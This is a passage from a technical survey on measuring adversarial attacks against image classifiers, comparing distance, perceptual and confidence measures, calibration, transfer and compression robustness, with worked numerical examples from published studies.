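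These results are encouraging, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the normally trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the images for which the solver did not reach the optimum, which were on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If the searches do worse on those images, the averages are too low. The figures also do not carry over to Euclidean distance. The network in the right-hand column of the table above had been trained against L∞ changes, and the established searches badly overestimated the Euclidean distance needed to fool it.

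For larger networks, the usual substitute for the minimum is the smallest distance that any search in a large pool has found for each image. Scionis and colleagues combine these distances into what they call the attack frontier. Adding searches to the pool can only move the frontier closer to the true minimum, though the remaining gap is unknown. A search that matches the frontier everywhere has done at least as well as every other search in the pool, but they may all have missed the same closer example.

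### Why the first hit may be far away

A search that stops at its first success gives an upper bound that can be extremely loose. Part of the excess comes from overshooting. If the prediction changes 0.3 from the original along some direction and the search moves in steps of 0.25, its first adversarial example is at 0.5. Binary search on the line between the original and the adversarial example easily corrects this. If the prediction changes only once on that line, ten more forward passes locate the change to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

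The direction matters more. Suppose the boundary between the two classes is flat and its nearest point is at distance r. A line at an angle θ to the shortest path crosses the boundary at

r / cos θ

If the decision boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance r, a search that moves at an angle θ to the shortest path crosses it at a distance of r/cos θ, which is 2r at 60 degrees. In an image with 3,072 values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path, with cos θ typically around 1/55. A search in such a direction has to go about 55 times as far as necessary, and half of all random directions never reach the boundary. FGSM uses the gradient but doesn't take the shortest path in Euclidean distance, because it changes sensitive and insensitive values by the same amount. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, cos θ is about 0.8, so the distance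 is about 25% too large even when ε is just large enough to reach the boundary.

These figures are only illustrations, because real decision boundaries curve and pixel values are limited. But they show why the distance at the first counterexample depends more on the search's step size and direction than on the model.

An adversarial example found quickly can also be far from the worst case within a fixed L∞ limit. *E-Globe* (2026) compares how low each method can push the quantity that a verifier minimises, which is negative when the property fails. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD found adversarial examples in 0.002 seconds on average, but its values were often more than 0.2 above the optimum. The paper's own method came within 0.005. These gaps are differences in the verifier's objective, not distances from the original input. A test engineer who only wants to refute the claim at that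 limit can ignore them, because any negative value is enough.

### Mean, median and success at a fixed distance

Suppose two searches succeed on the same five images, at these distances:

| | Distances | Mean | Median | Within 0.5 | Within 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Search B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

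A found a closer example for four of the five images, but B has the smaller mean because A's last distance, 3.2, raises A's mean. A has the smaller median, and still would if that distance were 30. There is also no natural way to include failed searches in the mean, as discussed above.

Measuring success at a fixed distance directly tests a claim of robustness up to that distance. But with a limit of 0.5, it counts adversarial examples at distances of 0.51 and 3.2 as equal failures, and in this comparison the limit determines which search does better. The limit can also change how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean limit, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Plotting success at all limits avoids having to choose one.

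Both searches attack the same images, so it also makes sense to compare their distances image by image, which can give a very different result from comparing the means. In the six L1 cases that the solver finished on the normally trained network, Carlini and colleagues report mean distances of 1.94 for the Carlini-Wagner method and 1.731 for the minimum, a reduction of about 11%. The average improvement per case was 34.9%. An image with a small distance hardly affects the means but counts as much as any other in the average of percentages. Six cases are too few to judge the method, but the same discrepancy can arise in larger samples. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* uses the median percentage gap, which is less sensitive to a few extreme images.

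### What people see at the same distance

Papers often treat a small distance as evidence that people won't notice the change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this with 399 participants recruited online. Each participant labelled 25 images by choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples made to fool only the network, and a third saw images changed to mislead people as well. Separate groups matter because a participant who had already seen the original would recognise the changed version more easily.

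For the digits, the second group saw JSMA's results, which had changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a team member edited 75 digits by hand, checking the network's output along the way and trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average.

Sharif and colleagues fixed the Euclidean distance at 6 in both altered groups. They started one search from images with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the other from images with low SSIM. After each step, they rescaled the change to keep its length at 6. They also used SSIM to steer the two searches apart in the L∞ test. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

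| Limit | Images | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean distance 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the study by Sharif and colleagues, the majority answer was wrong for every hand-edited digit. People were confident in their answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale. On CIFAR-10, participants misled by the changes were much less confident. Average confidence was 2.97 at Euclidean distance 6, compared with 4.31 for the unaltered images.

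A limit on distance doesn't guarantee that a person would still give the image its original label. This matters for defining adversarial examples as well as for hiding attacks. If changing 35 pixels turns a 3 into an 8, a network that classifies the image as an 8 is arguably correct, though a benchmark would count its answer as a mistake.

The limits in this study were generous, however. A Euclidean distance of 6 is 15 times the 0.4 at which Croce and colleagues compared searches on CIFAR-10, where 0.4 is a root mean square change of less than two grey levels. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted threshold in the literature, so they chose 6 themselves. They say that their results don't imply that published adversarial examples are visible, and that people may be impossible to fool at lower limits. The study does refute the idea that a distance common in such work is safe merely because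 it sounds small.

A small distance isn't necessary for similarity either. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, CIFAR-10-sized images of a dog and a horse that were slightly shifted and rotated. Both animals still look the same, but the Euclidean distances from the original images are at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, because moving an edge by one pixel changes many pixel values a great deal.

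Keeping the label is also a weaker requirement than going unnoticed. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested how noticeable the changes were by showing ten participants 40 adversarial images each, ten from each of four methods, all with the same perturbation limit of 16. Participants believed that half of the images were unaltered and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because participants had to pick exactly half of the images, the percentages measure only relative visibility, but they show that methods with the same limit can differ widely in it.

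### Distance as a common yardstick

Even so, Euclidean distance is useful for comparing searches. If two searches attack the same model and images, the one that finds adversarial examples at smaller distances refutes more robustness claims, whether or not people can see the changes. The distance takes one line of code to compute, is the same for everyone who uses the same scale, and allows proofs of lower bounds. Carlini and Wagner, relying on earlier work, treat such distances as reasonable but imperfect approximations of human perception. They chose L0, L2 and L∞ because most earlier work used one of the three, which also makes it easier to compare their results with that work.

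This defence of Euclidean distance works best at small distances, where nobody would dispute the original label. It also applies only when comparing searches that make the same kind of change. A search that rotates the image slightly will score poorly on Euclidean distance, even if it finds a failure that is more likely to occur in practice than any computed pattern of noise.

### SSIM and LPIPS

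Measures designed to match human judgment could in principle do better than Euclidean distance. SSIM compares small patches of two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal values, weighted to agree with people's judgments of similarity. It equals 0 for identical images and increases with the difference between them.

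The experiment by Sharif and colleagues is good evidence that SSIM measures something that Euclidean distance does not. Both groups of altered CIFAR-10 images were at Euclidean distance 6 from the originals, yet participants correctly labelled 89% of the images steered towards high SSIM and 57% of those steered towards low SSIM.

But SSIM is also a flawed measure of similarity. The slightly shifted and rotated horse has an SSIM of only 0.36. Sharif and colleagues also found two pictures of different animals that were more similar by this measure (0.89) than one of the pictures was to a noisy copy of itself (0.77).

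The numbers are also hard to interpret without a familiar comparison. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) provides some for changes of up to 8/255 per value. The mean LPIPS of its adversarial images was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The adversarial change was milder than the crop by SSIM, as one might expect because SSIM is sensitive to small shifts. The paper calls the change small but visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

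*RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, gives both measures at three L∞ limits:

| Limit | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

At 8/255 the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, almost as large as the mean, so attacks under the same limit distorted some images far more than others. *RAID* claims only that a low LPIPS indicates low measured distortion, not that people can't see the change.

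LPIPS relies on a neural network, so a search that minimises it may find changes that people notice but that barely affect the LPIPS score. It is safer to compute LPIPS afterwards, on the results of a search that did not use it, and to ask people directly when the test is about visibility.

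## Confidence of the wrong answer

Papers use the word "confidence" for at least three quantities. Let w be the wrong class that the model predicts for the changed image and y the correct class, with probabilities p_w and p_y and logits z_w and z_y. A paper may then report

- the probability of the wrong class, p_w, which is confidence in the strict sense
- the lead of the wrong class in probability, p_w − p_y
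- the logit margin, z_w − z_y

Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so p_w / p_y = exp(z_w − z_y). The logit margin therefore depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, while the other two quantities also depend on how much probability the remaining classes take up. Suppose the wrong class has a logit of 5, the correct class has 2 and every other class has 0:

| Number of classes | Probability of the wrong class | Lead in probability | Logit margin |
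|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.906 | 0.861 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 3 |

In each row, the model assigns the wrong class about 20 times the probability of the correct one. With 1,000 classes, its confidence in the wrong class is only 0.129, because the other 998 classes, though individually unlikely, together receive most of the probability.

The predicted class can have any probability above 1/m, where m is the number of classes. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a Samoyed, both with a perturbation of 0.03. The model labels one an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence and the other correctly with only 2.3%. An average confidence of 20% may therefore be high on ImageNet, though it is impossible on a two-class problem.

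### Multiplying all the logits by 10

Suppose a two-class model gives the wrong class a logit 0.1 higher than the correct one. Its confidence in the wrong class is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises that confidence to 0.731, and multiplying them by 100 instead raises it to 0.99995. Neither change affects the predicted class of any image or the distance between any adversarial example and its original.

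A model may make its mistakes with higher confidence than another simply because its logits are larger. The logit margin has the same problem, since scaling the logits scales the margin by the same factor. One remedy is to divide the margin by the same model's median margin on unaltered images it classifies correctly, which cancels any common factor.

The scale of the logits can change which of two searches looks better on the same model. Suppose that, on a ten-class model, search A returns an image with logits of 5 for the wrong class, 4.9 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Search B returns one with 1 for the wrong class and 0 for all the others. A has the higher confidence, 0.51 to 0.23. If all the logits are multiplied by 10, B has the higher confidence, 0.9996 to 0.73. B has the larger logit margin at either scale, so the margin is the safer measure for comparing searches on a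 single model.

Defensive distillation, a once-promising defence, increases the scale of a network's logits. It divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, during training but not when the network is in use. Training makes the logits larger to compensate. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation. The probabilities of all classes but the predicted one were often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero.

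Searches can then no longer follow the gradient of these probabilities. In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's search uses the logits and succeeded on every image. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance of the adversarial examples. Their distilled MNIST network required somewhat larger changes than their ordinary one (2.2 compared with 1.76 for random target classes), but the lack of correlation suggests that the temperature was not the reason.

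### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The standard way to correct a badly calibrated model is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. It is sensible to do this for each model before comparing them, because the original confidence scales are arbitrary, and after scaling, confidence roughly matches accuracy on ordinary images.

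That meaning doesn't extend to adversarial examples. They are all misclassified by definition, so the model's accuracy on them is zero and any confidence is too high. Calibration gets worse even under much milder changes. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose steadily with the severity of blur, noise and other corruptions for every method tested.

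Temperature scaling can also raise a model's confidence in its wrong predictions. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and tested the models on another. The average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four settings, while the overall calibration error changed little and in no consistent direction. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so dividing the logits by them made the logits larger. The same division would raise a model's confidence in adversarial examples, although the images in this test were not adversarial.

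### Why the closest examples have low confidence

At the decision boundary between the wrong and the correct class, the logit margin is zero, so the two classes have equal probabilities and neither can exceed 0.5. A minimum-norm search is designed to finish as close to this boundary as possible, so a successful search produces examples that the model misclassifies with low confidence.

Suppose the logit margin in a two-class model grows by 4 per unit of Euclidean distance and reaches zero at a distance of 0.5. A minimum-norm search that stops at 0.51 has a margin of 0.04 and a confidence of 0.51. A fixed-budget search that uses its full budget of 2 has a margin of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. A constant growth rate is only an approximation, but a reasonable one, since Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an original and its adversarial example,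 with a correlation above 0.9.

If a search checks the model's answer after every step and stops at the first adversarial example, it passes the decision boundary by at most the length of its last step. Small steps therefore lead to low confidence in the wrong answer, while a single large step, as in FGSM, can end far beyond the boundary. This helps explain why FGSM produced wrong answers with higher confidence than the greedy pixel search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan. A fixed-budget search also loses most of its confidence advantage if it stops at its first success.

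Even a search designed to maximise confidence may stop making progress. The usual cross-entropy loss for a target class t is −ln p_t, and its slope with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p_t), so at a confidence of 0.999 the slope is a thousandth of its largest possible size. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) averaged the logits of 50 adversarial examples and found that the margin soon levelled off under cross-entropy but kept growing under a loss that raises the target's logit directly.

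### The Carlini-Wagner objective and κ

Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean search lets the user choose how far past the boundary to go. For a target class t, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),  with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

While another class has the highest logit, f is positive and equals the gap between that logit and the target's. Once the target has the highest logit, f is negative and falls as the target's lead grows, until the lead reaches κ. A larger lead doesn't lower f any further, so the search can then improve only by reducing the distance. With κ = 5, for example, a lead of 2 gives f = −2, and any lead of 5 or more gives f = −5. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main results, so those adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary.

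The constant c determines how much misclassification matters relative to distance. On MNIST, the search rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the distances grew. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works for each image.

κ sets a minimum lead over the strongest rival, so the logit margin over the correct class is at least as large. In a model with m classes, a lead of κ guarantees a confidence of at least

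1 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−κ))

A logit margin of κ = 4 guarantees the wrong class a softmax probability of at least 0.86 with ten classes, but only 0.05 with 1,000. The same margin is also easier to reach on a model with larger logits, so using one value of κ for several models doesn't make the searches equally difficult.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f before choosing this one. Three of them correspond roughly to the three meanings of confidence. These are their results for random target classes on MNIST, with distances averaged over successes only:

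| What the search tries to achieve | Success rate | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability of at least 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Target ahead in probability | 44% | 3.22 |
| Target ahead in logits | 100% | 3.47 |

The second version has the smallest average distance, but it failed on more than half the cases, probably the harder ones. The first version is stricter than necessary, because a classifier can predict a class with a probability below 0.5.

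Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of some probability-based versions of their objective to the target's probability being almost flat near the original image. For one such version, the average slope was about a millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. If c, the weight on misclassification, is large enough to get the search moving, it is far too large later on, and the search then does little to keep the distance small.

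### One-pixel attacks: evolution against random search

The experiments in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* show how much reported confidence depends on its definition. The search uses differential evolution, an optimisation method that needs no gradients. Each candidate is one pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates, and each generation produces 400 more by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if the target's probability exceeds 50%.

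The paper defines confidence as the sum of the target-class probabilities over all successful perturbations, divided by the number of successes. For random search, which changes one random pixel to a random colour, it uses the highest target-class probability among 100 tries on each image. The results are for 500 images from a version of CIFAR-10 that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise altered pictures:

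| Network | Evolution, success | Evolution, confidence | Random, success | Random, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 79.40% | 49.70% | 87.73% |
| NiN | 72.85% | 75.02% | 41.72% | 75.83% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 15.57% | 59.90% |

Random search has the higher confidence on two of the three networks. This is weak evidence that it finds more convincing errors, because its figure is the best of 100 tries, while the evolutionary search stops soon after passing 50%. Random search also succeeds on far fewer images, presumably the easier ones. If each failure counts as a confidence of zero, the averages on AllConv are roughly 0.55 for evolution and 0.44 for random search, and evolution also has the higher average on the other two networks. These averages are approximate because one image can contribute several target classes to evolution's figure. The paper also gives both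 methods 80,000 evaluations but doesn't explain how that fits with 100 random tries per image.

The choice of images also had a large effect. The altered collection included images that the networks misclassified from the start. A second experiment used only correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, with slightly modified networks. The success rates fell to between 22.60% and 35.20%, and the average confidence to between 53.58% and 60.08%.

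On AlexNet, an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes, the evolutionary search fooled the model on 16.04% of 150 images, with an average confidence of 22.91%. One likely reason for the low confidence is the number of classes. Another, given in the paper, is that this version of the search only lowered the probability of the correct class and was not designed to raise that of any particular wrong one.

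### Is a confident error more serious?

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of a decade of research on adversarial attacks, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Small changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is. But an attacker who can change an image by a certain amount has no reason to use less, and can be expected to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. To assess security, the review therefore recommends maximising the wrong class's lead in score within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

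This argument is strongest when the system uses the confidence. If a hospital's software sends every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor, the doctor reviews an error at 0.55 but not one at 0.99. If the software passes on only the label, the two errors have the same effect.

A confidence threshold also gives attackers a new target, the human reviewers who check low-confidence predictions. The Samoyed image would go to a reviewer because the model classified it correctly with only 2.3% confidence. An attacker could overwhelm the reviewers with images like this without causing a single misclassification.

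Apart from thresholds, confident adversarial examples are useful because they should be harder to undo. If a disturbance can change the logit margin by at most 0.5, an example with a margin of 2 survives it, but one with a margin of 0.1 may not. Switching models, compressing the file or filtering out noise could each be such a disturbance, and there is some evidence on all three.

### Transfer to other models

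Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, searched for adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The share that also fooled the second model rose linearly with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. Reaching that share took κ = 40 when the second model was defensively distilled. In 32-bit arithmetic, the first model's confidence rounds to exactly 1 at both values of κ, so it doesn't reflect the twofold difference in logit margin.

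*Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) reports similar results for detectors of manipulated images. Transfer rates exceeded 80% in most cases once the required margin was large enough, though this sometimes increased distortion slightly.

These experiments don't show that confidence itself causes transfer, because a larger κ also pushes the image further from the original. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a useful approximation. If a search moves a distance ε along the gradient of the model it attacks, the loss of a second model rises by about

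ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos φ

where ∇ℓ is the second model's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. The increase depends on the size of the change, the sensitivity of the second model and how well the gradients align. The first model's confidence doesn't appear in the formula at all. The paper still uses maximum-confidence searches in its own experiments, on the grounds that they are widely known to transfer better. The two positions are compatible, since a search for maximum confidence normally uses all of ε and a minimum-norm search doesn't.

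A cleaner test would compare examples with different margins at the same distance. *Logit Margin Matters* comes closer to this by comparing loss functions. Examples made with the loss that kept increasing the margin transferred much better from one ImageNet network to another than examples made with cross-entropy, although that loss also raised the logits of other wrong classes.

The choice of the first model can also matter a great deal. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats transfer as a game in which the attacker picks a search method and, in one version, may also search on a model hardened against attack. This option multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet. An adversarial example that gets high confidence on a badly chosen model may therefore transfer less well than one that gets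 moderate confidence on a suitable model.

### Compression and noise filters

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested how well adversarial examples from several black-box methods withstand JPEG compression, which most images undergo when people upload them. It measured the loss of confidence, and under its strictest criterion an example survives if it loses less than 0.05. Most examples from ECLIPSE lost little, while very few from SimBA and SimBA-DCT still worked. This criterion is slightly odd, because a drop from 0.99 to 0.90 would seem to count as a failure even though the model is still wrong. It is better to report how many images the model still misclassifies after compression, and to give the change in confidence separately.

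In *RAID*'s tests, JPEG compression reduced the success rate of adversarial images against one family of AI-generated image detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. Images made with a larger perturbation limit held up better under compression. This fits the idea of a safety margin, but the larger limit may have helped for other reasons, such as leaving fewer changes small enough for compression to erase.

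*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) finds that a classifier can be more vulnerable when the search starts from an already compressed image. A test of whether adversarial examples survive compression should therefore state whether the compression came before or after the search.

The evidence that higher confidence helps adversarial examples evade detection is weaker. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of intensity levels in an image, smooths the image if it is complex, and flags it as adversarial if the predicted class changes. Liang, Li and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits altered with the Carlini-Wagner method. Raising κ from 0 to 4 increased the confidence of the adversarial examples from about 50% to over 90%, but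 the share detected fell only from 98.89% to 96.38%. However, the number missed more than tripled, from 11 to 36 out of 995, and κ = 4 is well below the values that gave reliable transfer.

Knowing about the detector helped the attacker much more than raising κ did. When Liang and colleagues changed the search to require the same wrong label before and after filtering, the attack succeeded in 67.37% of cases. An evaluation that only raises κ would make this detector look much better than it is.

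*Wild Patterns* describes an experiment with another kind of defence, which worked only against small perturbations. A humanoid robot's vision system rejected images whose internal representations were far from those of its training data. Larger perturbations made an image's representation indistinguishable from those of real objects in the target class, although the image still looked nothing like them.

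### Any misclassification refutes the claim

Formal definitions of robustness, including the one in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, don't involve confidence. The stop sign that the paper's network misclassified with a confidence of 0.79 therefore refutes robustness just as well as the speed-limit sign that it misclassified with 0.99. Requiring a minimum confidence would test a weaker claim, that the model makes no confident errors within the region.

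If the claim is that the model always gives the correct label within ε, a wrong answer disproves it even at low confidence. The example needs only a small margin to guard against rounding differences between machines. A developer who discards low-confidence examples is therefore discarding valid evidence against the claim.

A system with a confidence threshold needs only the weaker claim that no permitted image receives a wrong label with confidence above, say, 0.9. The search should then maximise confidence in a wrong label within ε. The developer should fix the temperature beforehand, because changing it could make the claim true or false without changing any predicted label.

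Confidence is a poor substitute for directly testing whether an adversarial example fools a second model or survives JPEG compression. Each test takes one forward pass and gives the result for that model or compression setting. The logit margin is more useful before such a test, for deciding how far past the decision boundary a search should go, especially when the attacker has no access to the second model or only one chance to fool it.

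## Why the measures rank methods differently

A linear model is simple enough for us to work out every measure by hand. Suppose a two-class model takes images of 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every pixel of the original is at 0.5. The correct class leads by 2.4 in logits. Brightening pixel i by δᵢ raises the wrong class's logit margin by wᵢδᵢ, where one "heavy" pixel has weight 5 and the other 99 have weight 1. The margin of the changed image is then

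M = 5δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀₀ − 2.4

and the confidence in the wrong class is 1 / (1 + exp(−M)). The image is adversarial as soon as M is above zero.

### Three searches on the same image

A *sign step*, which is FGSM with ε = 0.05, computes the gradient and adds 0.05 to every pixel. The margin becomes 5 × 0.05 + 99 × 0.05 − 2.4 = 2.8, so the confidence is 0.94. The Euclidean distance is √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.50. The search needs one gradient computation and one check.

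A *single-pixel search* uses no gradients. It turns one pixel at a time fully black or fully white and checks the result, which gives 200 candidates. Whitening an ordinary pixel adds only 0.5 to the margin, but whitening the heavy pixel adds 2.5, which brings M to 0.1 and the confidence to 0.525. This is the only counterexample among the 200 candidates, and a search in random order takes about 100 queries on average to find it. The distance is 0.50 because one pixel has moved by 0.5.

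The *shortest step* changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The weights have a Euclidean length of √(25 + 99) ≈ 11.14, so a step of length d gives M = 11.14d − 2.4, which reaches zero at d = 2.4 / 11.14 ≈ 0.2155. A search can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1.11, the longest step that keeps the heavy pixel in range. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about 0.001. If the search then goes on to 0.22 to guard against rounding, M is 0.05 and the confidence is 0.51. The total is one gradient and 12 checks, including one check at 1.11 and one at 0.22.

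| | Sign step | Single-pixel search | Shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and checks | 1 + 1 | up to 200 checks | 1 + 12 |
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Euclidean distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Confidence | 0.94 | 0.525 | 0.51 |

The sign step does best on time and confidence, the single-pixel search on share of pixels changed, and the shortest step on distance. All three succeeded on the same image and model, so the different rankings can't be due to failed attacks or differences between networks.

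### Information, objectives and stopping rules

The searches take different amounts of time because they use different information. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) breaks well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, one of which turns a gradient into a step. Its rules for L∞ distance, Euclidean distance and pixel count give the directions of the three searches above. The rule for pixel count keeps only the gradient's largest entry, so a single-pixel search with access to the gradient would pick the heavy pixel first and need one check instead of up to 200.

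The shortest step doesn't need its halvings either if the search assumes that the model is linear. DeepFool makes this assumption at each iteration and divides the gap between the two scores by the length of the gradient of their difference, which here gives 2.4 / 11.14 directly. All three searches would then take one gradient and one check, and they would still disagree on the other three measures. (The two-class example flatters DeepFool a little. Sheatsley and colleagues note that it needs the derivatives of every class's score, as JSMA does, so its cost grows with the number of classes.)

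The methods change different shares of the pixels because only the single-pixel search tries to change few. According to *SparseFool* (2018), finding the fewest pixels that fool a network is NP-hard in general. It is easy in the linear example only because each pixel's effect doesn't depend on the others.

The disagreement between distance and confidence has a third cause, the stopping rule. The sign step goes well past the decision boundary, while the shortest step stops just beyond it. We can remove this difference by keeping each direction and moving all three searches to a common stopping point:

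| Direction | Distance at the decision boundary | Confidence at distance 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels equally | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Heavy pixel only | 0.48 | 0.525 |
| In proportion to weight | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Distance and confidence now rank the directions in the same order. The shortest step had the lowest confidence of the three only because it stopped early. At distance 0.50, the same direction gives the highest confidence. Going further along any direction raises both distance and margin, so choosing where to stop still involves a trade-off between them.

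*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls minimum-norm searches "zero-confidence attacks" because they usually end on the decision boundary. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) points out that if such a search is set to require a larger margin, for example through κ, its results no longer minimise the perturbation. The distances found by two such searches are therefore comparable only if both require the same margin.

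Using a common stopping point doesn't always settle the ranking on real networks. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined why studies with correct results rank the same attacks in opposite orders. It plotted success rate against Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 for BIM, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps, and for a version of BIM with momentum. The momentum version has the higher success rate at smaller distances, but the curves cross near 100% and BIM is ahead after that, so two studies that fix different distances can rank the attacks in opposite orders. Wu and colleagues also found that the best parameter settings for some attacks change with the distance, which can also lead to different rankings.

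*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) compares four attacks first at the same perturbation limit, 16/255, and then at whatever limit each needs to succeed about 50% of the time. It treats both comparisons as partial views of the same trade-off between success and visibility. It favors the second for attacks that have to transfer to another model, because these attacks differ in how well they transfer.

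### Local search against FGSM

The 2016 experiments by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, which measured confidence, share of pixels changed and time, show the same disagreements on trained networks. The two researchers call their greedy pixel search "local search". They ran FGSM once for each possible label and kept the best result. The figures below are for a Network-in-Network model trained with batch normalisation, while the CIFAR-10 comparison in the opening section used the same design trained without it.

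| | Local search | FGSM (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after the attack | 97.63% | 70.69% |
| Confidence in the wrong class | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Share of pixels changed | 3.75% | 100% |
| Time per adversarial example | 0.68 s | 0.01 s |

Excluding the roughly 12% of unaltered images that the network misclassified, the local search fooled it on about 97% of the images and FGSM on about 67%. FGSM was 68 times as fast and produced somewhat more confident errors, but the local search changed far fewer pixels.

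Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan don't report Euclidean distance, but their averages allow an estimate. FGSM moves all 3,072 values by 0.2, which gives a distance of 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 11.1 on their normalised scale. The local search changes at most 115 values, but its average absolute change over all 3,072 is 0.04, or about 123 in total. For a given total, the Euclidean distance is smallest when all the changes are equal, so an image with these averages is at least 123 / √115 ≈ 11.5 from the original. Because the published 0.04 is rounded, this bound could be anywhere between 10 and 13. The local search's image is therefore probably no closer to the original than FGSM's, even though its average change per value is only a fifth as large. In the linear example, the sign step and the single-pixel search were also at the same distance.

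The choice of ε also affects the comparison. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan chose 0.2 as the smallest value at which FGSM began to compete with their method. Reducing ε to 0.1 lowered the percentage of adversarial images by around 10% on this type of network. It would also have halved FGSM's distance to about 5.5, well below the estimate for the local search.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give results for both methods in 14 combinations of data set and network. FGSM is faster and produces higher confidence in all 14, and the local search always changes fewer pixels. FGSM causes more errors in only three, including both networks without batch normalisation on STL10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs. On one of these networks, it raised the error rate to 87.16%, compared with 52.65% for the local search. One likely reason is that the local search could change at most 750 pixels, which is about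 8% of an STL10 image but 73% of a CIFAR-10 image.

The corresponding MNIST row is a poor basis for comparing confidence:

| | Local search | FGSM (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the attack | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Error rate after the attack | 91.42% | 1.65% |
| Confidence in the wrong class | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Share of pixels changed | 2.24% | 100% |
| Time per adversarial example | 0.64 s | 0.02 s |

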